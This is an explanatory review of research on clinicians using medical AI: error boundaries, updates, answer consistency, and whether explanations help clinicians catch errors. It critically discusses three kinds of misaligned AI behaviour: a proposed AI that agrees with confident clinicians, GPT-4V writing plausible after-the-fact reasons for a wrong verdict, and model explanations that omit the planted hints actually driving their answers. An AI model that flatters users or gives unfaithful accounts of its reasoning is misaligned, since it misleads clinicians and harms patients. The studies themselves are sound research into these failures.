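- The clinician must remember to take over. If they do so for only some of the 150, chosen at random, they have to manage about 65% of them before System A comes out ahead.
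- System A must make few errors elsewhere. With 28 more scattered among the other 850 patients, the team would make about 51 errors and System B would win.
- The errors must do similar harm, and somebody must have time to assess 150 patients.

These conditions are demanding, though a known weakness, such as difficulty with plaster casts, could meet them. An error rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they are met. System B would have been within the Copenhagen staff's average limit of 6.8% and System A would have exceeded it, even though System A leaves fewer patients with a wrong answer.

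System A might also lose clinicians' trust. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who ignores the AI when confident and sometimes follows it when unsure. The more often the AI disagrees with the person in cases where they are confident, the less likely they are to follow it when unsure. If it contradicts a doctor in 30% of the confident cases, the doctor takes its advice in only 70% of the unsure ones. A doctor can easily correct an AI that errs on easy cases, but under this model those errors also make the doctor ignore it more often on difficult cases, where it could help.

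Amin and colleagues propose switching between two AIs, one that agrees with people, used where they are confident, and one that is as accurate as possible, used where they are not. In tests that simulated decisions partly from data on real people's accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI. A hospital should hesitate before adopting it, because an AI that agrees with confident clinicians can't warn them when they are wrong. Amin and colleagues also assume that disagreement in one kind of case damages trust in another. Someone who knows which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong has no reason to lose trust in the others, so teaching clinicians to recognise those cases is an alternative to hiding the disagreements.

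### When an update moves the errors

An improved version of a program may fail on different patients than the old one did. In Bansal and colleagues' example, a doctor uses a readmission program that is 95% accurate and learns over a year that it is dependable for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors and keeps trusting the program for those patients.

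A hypothetical example shows how an update like this can do harm. Suppose the old version made 50 errors per 1,000 patients, all within a group of 75 younger patients. The doctor took over that group, was right 85% of the time, and made about 11 errors. The new version makes 20 errors, all on elderly patients, and the doctor accepts every one. The doctor also still takes over the 75 younger patients and makes the same 11 errors, although the program now gets all of those patients right. The program's errors have fallen from 50 to 20, but the team's have risen from about 11 to 31.

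Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

In the example, the old version was right about 950 patients and the new one is wrong about 20 of those, so the score is 930 ÷ 950, or 0.98. The score is high even though every remaining error is new. If the old version had also made all 20 errors, the score would have been 1, so the best and worst possible updates of this accuracy differ by only 0.02. Bansal and colleagues write that the score is 0 if all the errors are new, but under their formula it reaches 0 only if the new version fails on every case the old one got right. For accurate systems, the share of remaining errors that are new is more informative. It would be 100% for the readmission update and 0% for an update whose 20 errors were all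 ones the old version also made.

Developers can make updates more compatible by changing how they train them. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce a penalty for wrong or uncertain answers. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty that applies only to cases the old version got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + *λ* × ordinary penalty on cases the old version got right

With *λ* set to 1, training penalises an error on one of those cases twice as heavily as an error on any other. Training the new version to imitate the old one worked less well, partly because the new version can copy the old one's mistakes.

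They tried this on records of prisoners, borrowers and hospital patients. Without the extra penalty, compatibility could be very low. A simple model that predicted deaths in hospital became better at ranking patients by risk after training on 5,000 examples instead of 200, but its compatibility score was 0.40, meaning it was wrong about 60% of the patients the first version had got right. A first version built on 200 examples is very crude, so updates to mature products should change less. With the penalty, developers could gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, though very high compatibility made the models less accurate.

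In the 150-round assembly-line game, some players received an update after round 75 that raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some of them, the update only narrowed the errors, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, and their scores rose. For others, the update was incompatible, meaning that Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. These players scored lower than players who received no update, because they had to learn the boundary again.

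The game's payoffs made this result likely. A player who knew the boundary perfectly would average 3.4 cents a round after the update, only 0.2 cents more than before. Accepting one wrong label costs 16 cents, which would take 80 rounds to recover at that rate, and only 75 remained. Players' scores did settle again after the disruption, so a more accurate version could still bring a net benefit over thousands of patients, though not to those harmed while clinicians were relearning.

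Regulators deal with updates mainly by asking manufacturers to plan them. In 2022 the United States Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It can then release updates covered by the plan without applying again, but other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness need a new review. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

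An updated device can satisfy such a plan and still fail on different patients than before. If the plan set a target only for overall accuracy, the readmission update would pass easily. A separate target for elderly patients could stop it. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were elderly, accuracy in that group would have dropped from 100% to 90%. The FDA's guidance also asks manufacturers how they will inform users about updates. A notice that accuracy has risen to 98% would only reinforce the doctor's mistake, but a warning about elderly patients would let the doctor adjust. Medical device rules cover products that their makers intend for medical use, so a general chatbot that a doctor happens to consult can change without such a plan.

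### Teaching people where an AI fails

Clinicians who discover an AI's error boundary by trial and error put patients at risk, so it would be better to teach it to them. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tested software that grouped the cases in which an AI failed and described each group in words. People studied the descriptions and practised. Afterwards they classified images more accurately with an AI's help, but they did no better at answering exam questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5.

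Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. They suggest that a pattern is worth teaching if it has high coverage and a high error ratio. Coverage is the share of the AI's errors that fall within the pattern, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers within it divided by the number of right ones. System A's group of 150 patients has a coverage of 100% and an error ratio of 100 ÷ 50 = 2, which makes it an ideal pattern to teach.

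Real error patterns were weaker. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill each one tests and kept those skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while the more capable GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Both models are old, and errors may cluster in ways that a school curriculum doesn't capture. But if the same holds in medicine, clinicians will have fewer error patterns to learn as models improve, because most of the remaining errors will be scattered.

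GPT-3.5 did have teachable patterns on the exam questions, so their absence can't explain Mozannar and colleagues' result. Poor descriptions of the patterns were part of the problem. When descriptions were rated from 1 to 5 on how well they matched a known pattern, those from the 2023 method never averaged above 3.25. Descriptions from a language model that was shown the errors and asked what they had in common often scored close to 4.

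Stringham and colleagues also think the 2023 experiment measured the wrong thing, because a person may realise that the AI will probably get a question wrong without knowing the right answer. They therefore asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. The participants then studied the AI's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen participants became better at anticipating its failures.

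The average hides declines in some subjects. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. There was no comparison group that saw the questions twice without a lesson, but people seem to have applied the descriptions too broadly. A clinician who learned that a program does poorly with "complex" patients could make the same mistake and distrust it for patients it handles well. A more specific description, such as "films taken through a plaster cast", leaves less room for this error.

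Anticipating a system's failures helps patients only if someone else can do better on those cases. System A's team did well because the clinician was right about 85% of the patients in the difficult group, whereas the system was right about a third. If the clinician had also been right about only a third, knowing which patients the system was likely to get wrong would not have helped them, unless it prompted a call to a specialist.

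Explanations can also teach people when an AI is likely to fail. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which people played a version of the computer game StarCraft II and could hand some of their troops to an AI that was useful in some situations and harmful in others. They started with badly mistaken ideas about the AI, apparently drawn from the AI opponents in commercial games. Playing alongside it didn't measurably correct these ideas, but reviewing replays that showed what had driven each of its actions, along with its estimate of how well it would do, improved both their understanding and their scores. Clinicians may likewise bring expectations from older software.

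Some AI systems have no boundary between success and failure that is simple enough to teach. Druce and colleagues had earlier trained an AI to play the arcade game Amidar. It played about as well as a person and appeared to dodge enemies skilfully. When they marked part of the board as already visited, which made the game no harder, its score fell sharply. It had memorised good moves for familiar positions, and they could find no sensible explanation for its choices.

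### Asking a medical language model twice

The programs in these examples always give the same answer for the same patient. A language model may give different answers, so one patient can fall on either side of its error boundary depending on when the clinician asks. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested this by asking three chatbots the same 150 questions about respiratory illness twice.

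| Chatbot | Clinically consistent answers | Contradictory recommendations | Major differences in urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.3% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.7% | 3.3% | 5.3% |

Outright contradictions were rare, but a hospital that asked the most consistent of the three 1,000 such questions a month could expect about 60 answers that would differ in a clinically meaningful way if it asked again. Consistency has probably improved, since an older study of breast cancer patients cited in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* found that only 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent, though its tasks and standards were different.

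Answers can also differ in what they mention. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each, and listed the diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts that each answer added. Of all the concepts in two answers to the same question, about 65% appeared in both answers for GPT-5.3 and 62% for GPT-5.4. Two answers that each name six concepts would come close to this by sharing five, and the sixth might be trivial or might be the test that finds the disease.

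The wording of a question also affects how consistently models answer. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatments. When they asked the same question twice, the two answers agreed on what the evidence showed 76.2% of the time. When one question was positive ("Does X work?") and the other negative ("Does X not work?"), agreement fell to 72.0%. In longer conversations, where the simulated patient kept pressing the same view, agreement was 70.7%, compared with 78.4% when the patient's wording stayed the same. Most of the inconsistency therefore occurred even without a change in wording. The figures may overstate the inconsistency, because a shift from "better" to "uncertain" counted as a disagreement and half the models were small.

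Other studies seem to show much steadier models, but high similarity scores could hide medically important differences between answers. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports average scores of 0.93 to 0.97 for answers to repeated and reworded questions about bird flu. These scores come from software that compares texts by their general meaning. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that such software may rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as very similar.

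Alkaeed and colleagues took more care to check that their rewordings kept the same meaning. They produced 2,000 variants of 200 medical exam questions, filtered them with software, and had a clinician check them, which left 1,761. They then tested 16 small models, set up so that only a change in wording could change the answer. Extra medical training didn't reliably make the models steadier, and their confidence wasn't a useful guide to when they might be wrong. One model averaged 90% confidence on a set of questions but got only 40% of them right. Larger models may do better. On questions about Finnish patient records, *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that agreement between answers to two wordings ranged from 43.4% for a small model to 97.9% for a much larger one.

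Consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five styles of prompt on 77 of 200 exam questions. A clinician who asked again to check the answer would have found the repetition reassuring.

Asking a model the same question twice helps catch errors only when they are random. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and is wrong 20% of the time. If every answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, asking each question twice produces about 320 pairs of conflicting answers, which a clinician can look into, and about 40 pairs in which both answers are wrong. If the model is instead always wrong on the same 200 questions, asking twice exposes none of the errors, and only knowledge of the pattern can help. A language model's scattered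 errors may therefore be easier to catch than System B's, provided they change from one attempt to the next and someone has time to look into the conflicting answers.

Conflicts between a model's answers may follow a pattern. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* had five models check the same prescriptions twice. The two least consistent, Doubao and Qwen, gave different answers mostly on drug interactions and on whether a drug suited the diagnosis. They were stable on simple rules, such as whether a drug was in the right form. A pharmacist could use this pattern to decide which answers to check, though a stable answer isn't necessarily correct.

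What clinicians learn about a language model may soon be out of date. Pu and colleagues compared the ChatGPT website with the direct connection researchers use to test the same models. The website asked patients for more information more often than the direct connection did with GPT-5.3, but less often with GPT-5.4. A hospital that tested one model through one route would therefore have learned little about how the next would behave when its staff used it. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and was no longer available in ChatGPT by early August, so clinicians had about five months to learn where it went wrong.

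## Whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors

Clinicians who haven't had time to learn where an AI system fails must judge each output individually, and explanations are meant to help them do so. For example, a doctor who sees that a program diagnosed pneumonia because of a shadow in the lung can examine the shadow, but can ignore a diagnosis based on the patient's collarbone. This assumes that a wrong answer will come with a bad reason, and that a clinician who sees the reason will notice that it is bad.

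Using an explanation to catch AI errors is like running a medical test for them. Suppose an AI is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. A doctor finds the explanation suspicious for 60 of those 100, and also for 90 of the 900 patients about whom the AI is right. The AI is then wrong in 60 of the 150 cases the doctor suspects, or 40%, and the doctor misses the other 40 errors because their explanations look sound. Now suppose the software can produce a convincing explanation for any answer, so the doctor suspects 10% of cases whether the AI is right or wrong. The AI is then wrong in 10 of the 100 suspected cases, which matches its overall error rate, so the explanations haven't helped the doctor find errors. Even when a suspicion is justified, it helps the patient only if the doctor has a better answer.

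### Where regulators rely on clinicians' review

American regulation of some software depends on this assumption. Under a 2016 law, decision support software doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. The developer must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

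The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance in effect since January, recommends that developers support such a review with a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, which patients its data came from and how it performed in clinical studies, including any groups for whom its performance is untested or highly variable. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. These recommendations go well beyond explaining a single output, because they include evidence of the software's reliability and some warning of where it may fail.

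The agency also discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which gets worse when people have to act fast. Software for urgent decisions therefore can't meet the fourth condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review anything. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), this approach hasn't changed since the 2022 guidance, and the agency still hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical.

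For exempt software, the clinician's review replaces the regulator's. Yet the fourth condition concerns what the developer intends. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but its recommendations on this condition don't include showing that clinicians notice wrong advice.

The European Union's AI Act rests on a similar assumption. Its article on human oversight requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it.

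Most experiments on whether clinicians notice an AI's bad reasons used X-rays, scans or photographs. Programs that analyse medical images can't qualify for the American exemption, so these experiments test the assumption behind the exemption more than they test exempt products.

### Heat maps that showed the wrong reasons

In 2022 and 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a test with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

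Each clinician assessed two patients without help and six with an AI's ratings. Three of the six ratings came from a model the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate, and three from models they had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map with each rating.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. For one patient who didn't have pneumonia, the heat map highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

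| AI ratings shown | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased models | −11.3 points |
| Biased models with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps seem to have reduced the harm from the biased models by about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful partial benefit. But clinicians would have recovered all 11.3 points if they had recognised and ignored every biased rating, and even the top of the interval is less than two thirds of that.

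The heat maps did pick out the irrelevant features the model was using, but they still didn't help much. The problem was therefore different from the one that mainly worries philosophers who criticise after-the-fact explanations, which is that the explanations may be unfaithful. According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A highlighted collarbone shows where the model found its evidence, but the clinician has to work out that the evidence was the patient's age, which is hard to do from one X-ray. Someone who saw 20 heat maps in a row, all of elderly patients and highlighting bones, would have a much better chance, but each participant saw only three biased ratings.

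### Boxes, examples and annotations

Another experiment tested two other kinds of explanation on 220 American physicians. Radiologists made up 132 of them, the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine, and about four fifths were still in training. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI, which was right about six and wrong about two. Some saw a box around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a typical example of the diagnosis beside the patient's X-ray, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. The researchers called this comparison a global explanation because it describes how the tool works in general, but it is closer to a local one because it explains one patient's result.

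When the AI's advice was correct, physicians made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time if they saw boxes and 85.3% if they saw examples. When the advice was wrong, they did so 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples, and the difference between those two figures could be due to chance. For one patient with a collapsed lung, 97% of physicians who received correct advice recognised the condition, compared with 26% of those whose AI diagnosed pneumonia.

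In this experiment, neither type of explanation made wrong advice easy to spot. Radiologists on the research team had prepared the explanations by hand to resemble those of a good system, so the wrong diagnoses came with plausible boxes and examples. Every physician saw an explanation, and none recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so the experiment can't show how many would have been right alone, or whether the AI's diagnosis would have misled them less without an explanation.

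Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression. Some descriptions came with an AI's choice of antidepressant and one of several kinds of explanation. The AI's recommendations didn't measurably bring the clinicians' choices closer to those of experts. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, clinicians made worse choices than they did without the AI.

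Morey and colleagues (2025) had 450 nursing students and 12 nurses assess ten past patients for signs of an imminent emergency, with the help of an AI's predictions, annotations of the patient's data, or both. Each kind of help improved their judgements when the AI was most correct and worsened them when it was most misleading. Showing annotations alongside the predictions didn't stop misleading predictions from worsening judgements.

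Explanations sometimes raise clinicians' overall accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with an AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when it came with an explanation, although 20 of them did worse with the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. With heat maps added, accuracy was 88.5%, which was not significantly higher. But accuracy can rise because people accept more of the AI's correct answers. To find out whether explanations help clinicians catch errors, researchers have to report separate results for the cases the AI got wrong.

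### Written reasons and the public

Language models can now write explanations in ordinary prose. These are easier to follow than heat maps, and that might make a mistake easier to notice or easier to believe. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared prose explanations with heat maps in two large experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

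In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They judged each photograph with and without an AI, which was right about ten and wrong about two. The AI's verdict came with a confidence score alone, or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can analyse images.

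| What people saw with the verdict | Overall change in accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 points | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 points | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 points | +13.4 | −21.1 |

People gained the most from written reasons when the AI was right and lost the most when it was wrong. Every kind of explanation fits this pattern, as one would expect if explanations make people follow the AI more often without helping them judge when they should. The extra loss from written reasons, compared with the AI's verdict alone, was only just statistically significant.

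The written reasons still produced the best overall result, because the AI was usually right. Compared with a bare verdict, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for other systems, written reasons would raise overall accuracy for any AI that was right in a share *a* of cases such that

4.8 × *a* > 6.5 × (1 − *a*), or *a* > 0.58

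However, this calculation gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm, and most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles. A developer who cared mainly about missed cancers would need to know how many of the extra errors were melanomas.

Three dermatologists had rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, written reasons had the clearest advantage over heat maps and similar images among the explanations the dermatologists rated poorly, so people can't have been judging the content very carefully.

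The verdict also came from a separate image classifier, and GPT-4V wrote a case for it afterwards without describing how the classifier had reached it. In one example, the classifier had called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other. GPT-4V rarely invented features, and more often relied on signs that were only partly present or hard to see. Reasons written to fit a verdict will expose an error only when the model writing them can't find a good case for the verdict, and an irregular mole has many features that could support a verdict of melanoma.

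### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They looked at 12 images of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most of the images showed eczema, Lyme disease, the rash pityriasis rosea or a skin lymphoma. The AI diagnosed roughly four in five correctly.

Without help, the physicians got the diagnosis right on their first choice only 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by about 2 points at most, whichever explanation they saw, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, calls expertise a firewall. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's explanation that clinicians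 already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, "so a bad explanation gets caught".

This may be true, but the experiment is poorly suited to showing it, because accuracy that starts at 11.5% can't fall by 21 points. If the lay participants would have scored about 70% unaided on the photographs the AI got wrong, written reasons reduced their correct answers by about 30%. The same proportional loss would lower the physicians' accuracy by only about 3.5 points. With about 38 physicians for each kind of explanation, each seeing two or three wrong AI verdicts, that is roughly three fewer correct answers per group, a difference that could easily go unnoticed.

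Accuracy also doesn't capture most of the ways the AI could have misled these physicians. Nearly nine in ten of their unaided answers were already wrong, and a physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis had followed bad advice, but the score stayed the same. To count such cases, researchers would have to report how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer.

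Because the two tasks weren't comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were right only about cases the AI also got right. But people can get this label without deferring to the AI. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time without seeing any AI will be wrong about both of two given cases 78% of the time, and about all three of three given cases 69% of the time. The students may simply have known less about skin disease. A small difference between students and physicians remained after Xu and colleagues allowed for expertise in dermatology, which is some evidence that experience protects against deference.

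The clinicians in Jabbour's study started with higher accuracy, at 73%, but it still fell by 11 points, so medical training alone isn't a dependable defence against AI errors.

Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose less with written reasons (17.7 points) than with the bare prediction (25.8 points), although this difference could be chance. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures from the published paper, and the same losses for lay people, so the main results didn't change between the preprint and the journal.

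One benefit of written reasons was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 unaided. This advantage remained when the AI was wrong. A physician who feels unsure when they are likely to be wrong can ask for a second opinion, which could catch an error even if the physician has no better diagnosis.

The images also suggest an error boundary might have been more useful than an explanation. The AI tended to outperform people when a disease was subtle, and people did better when symptoms were atypical or something unexpected appeared in the image. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether telling physicians about this pattern would help.

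### Radiologists with advice from a language model

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested how written explanations affected radiologists' diagnoses. The study gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

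Radiologists who saw step-by-step arguments were the most accurate, 12.2 points above the control group and 7.2 above those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the arguments helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but the results for cases where GPT-4's advice was wrong don't support this very well.

| Form of advice | Cases GPT-4 got wrong | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis |
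|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5 of 20 | 30.6% |
| List of five | 7 of 20 | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 4 of 20 | 30.4% |

The percentages include cases in which the explanation was wrong. Radiologists repeated GPT-4's mistake equally often whether they had seen a full argument or hardly any explanation, so the arguments don't seem to have helped them spot errors. A simpler reason for the better results is that GPT-4 was more accurate when it produced step-by-step arguments (80% against 75%). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the arguments no longer made a significant difference. However, a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still found better results with the arguments, so GPT-4's accuracy may not fully explain the improvement.

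The list of five stands out as harmful. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so the reader stops thinking of others. However, GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each format, and the radiologists did not record an answer before getting help, so some of the seven cases may have been ones that most radiologists would have got wrong in the same way on their own.

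Few radiologists seem to have checked the arguments closely. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, radiologists who saw step-by-step arguments agreed with it in 94.0% of cases, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. They seem to have compared the diagnosis with their own reading of the scan and paid less attention to GPT-4's reasoning, which is a reasonable way to work but doesn't require an explanation.

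Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received sound recommendations throughout, while the other received deliberately wrong ones for three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. Part of the gap is due to the good advice that the second group didn't receive for those three cases. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that clinicians who know how AI systems work will catch the systems' mistakes.

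Reading a language model's explanation more carefully would help doctors only partly, because the explanation may leave out what determined the answer. In Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, explanations often left out the planted hints. A doctor who checked every medical statement in such an explanation still wouldn't find the cause of the error. The doctor could reject the answer if the stated reasons were medically wrong, whether or not they were the model's real reasons, so unfaithful reasons are most dangerous when they are all true but the conclusion is false.

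### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If explanations don't reliably expose errors, a hospital could change when clinicians see the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues assigned participants either to decide first and then see the AI's advice, or to see the advice first and then reconsider with it hidden. Among physicians who received written reasons, seeing the AI's advice first raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

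That recommendation is sensible but is based on few people. The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of explanation and order, with about 19 physicians in each, so a 19-point increase amounts to three or four physicians. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 points and wasn't significant. In both experiments, the order made no measurable difference to accuracy by the end, when everyone had received the same information.

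Deciding first can also make clinicians less likely to accept good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but barely helped afterwards. Suppose a clinician and an AI would disagree about 160 patients, and the AI is right about 120 of them. A clinician who sees the AI's advice first follows it in 80% of these cases, and one who decides first follows it in 50%. If neither can tell when the AI is right, the one who decides first accepts 12 fewer wrong suggestions but also 36 fewer correct ones.

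| | AI errors accepted | Clinician's own errors kept | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| Clinician first | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The clinician who decides before seeing the AI's answer catches more of its errors but leaves more patients with a wrong diagnosis. Deciding first reduces the number of wrong diagnoses only if it makes the clinician more selective about which AI answers to reject, or if the AI is no better than the clinician in the cases where they disagree. Recording the clinician's first answer also shows where the two disagreed, so the hospital can send those cases to someone else.

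### Keeping the AI's result off the record

The fear of blame may also stop a clinician from overruling a machine. Bernstein and colleagues, who later ran the mock-jury experiments, tested this in 2023 by having six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists had no AI the first time. In the other three sessions, they saw results that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had made the results wrong for 12 of the X-rays. In one of these sessions, the radiologists believed nobody would keep the AI's results. In the other two, they believed the results would stay on file, and in one of those the AI also outlined any suspicious region.

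When the AI wrongly marked abnormal X-rays as normal, the radiologists missed about 33% of them if the AI's result stayed on file and 27% if it didn't, compared with 3% when they read the X-rays without AI. When it wrongly marked normal X-rays as abnormal, they asked for an unnecessary scan 86% of the time with the result on file and about 80% without, compared with 51% when they had no AI. Removing the record seems to have helped a little, which fits the idea that radiologists worry about having to justify a disagreement, but most of the AI's influence remained.

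The outlines helped more with misses, which fell from 33% to 21%. This is one of the few signs that a local explanation can protect against an AI's errors. The result is puzzling, because an AI that finds nothing suspicious has nothing to outline. Perhaps seeing what the AI had marked on other X-rays made the radiologists less willing to accept a plain all-clear. The study involved six radiologists, four wrongly cleared X-rays and four readings of the same images, so the effect needs repeating before a hospital relies on it.

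Deleting the AI's results would also be bad for later patients, because a hospital could no longer compare those results with what eventually happened and learn which patients the AI tends to be wrong about.

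## Whether explanations change clinicians' trust and reliance

An explanation might make clinicians more willing to tolerate an AI's errors even if it doesn't help them catch those errors. When clinicians say they could accept mistakes from a system they understood, they mean something closer to this tolerance than to catching errors. To test whether explanations have this effect, researchers have to measure how clinicians feel about a tool and how far they follow it, both with and without explanations, and preferably before and after the tool makes an error.

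*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI advice. It excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants because their results may not hold for other clinicians. Nineteen of the 45 studies examined explanations. Of those 19, 10 measured trust or a related attitude, and 13 measured performance.

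| Effect of adding explanations | Trust and related attitudes | Performance with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 4 studies | 5 studies |
| No clear change | 3 studies | 6 studies |
| Decreased | 3 studies | 2 studies |

The review's abstract reports that explanations increased clinicians' trust, but fewer than half of the studies that measured trust found an increase. Counting studies is also crude, because it gives a slight effect in 40 people the same weight as a large one in 400.

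### When less trust is the better result

In two of the three studies where trust fell, it fell when the explanations accompanied incorrect advice. A fall in trust can be a good result, because doctors should trust a recommendation less when the reason given for it is poor.

Averages can hide this. Suppose an AI is right in 75% of cases. An explanation raises doctors' trust by 1 point on a ten-point scale when the AI is right and lowers it by 3 points when the AI is wrong. The average change is

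0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0

An explanation can leave average trust unchanged by raising trust when the AI is right and lowering it when the AI is wrong, which is what a hospital would want. A researcher who looked only at the average would report that this explanation had no effect on trust, and an explanation that raised trust by 1 point in every case, right or wrong, would look more successful.

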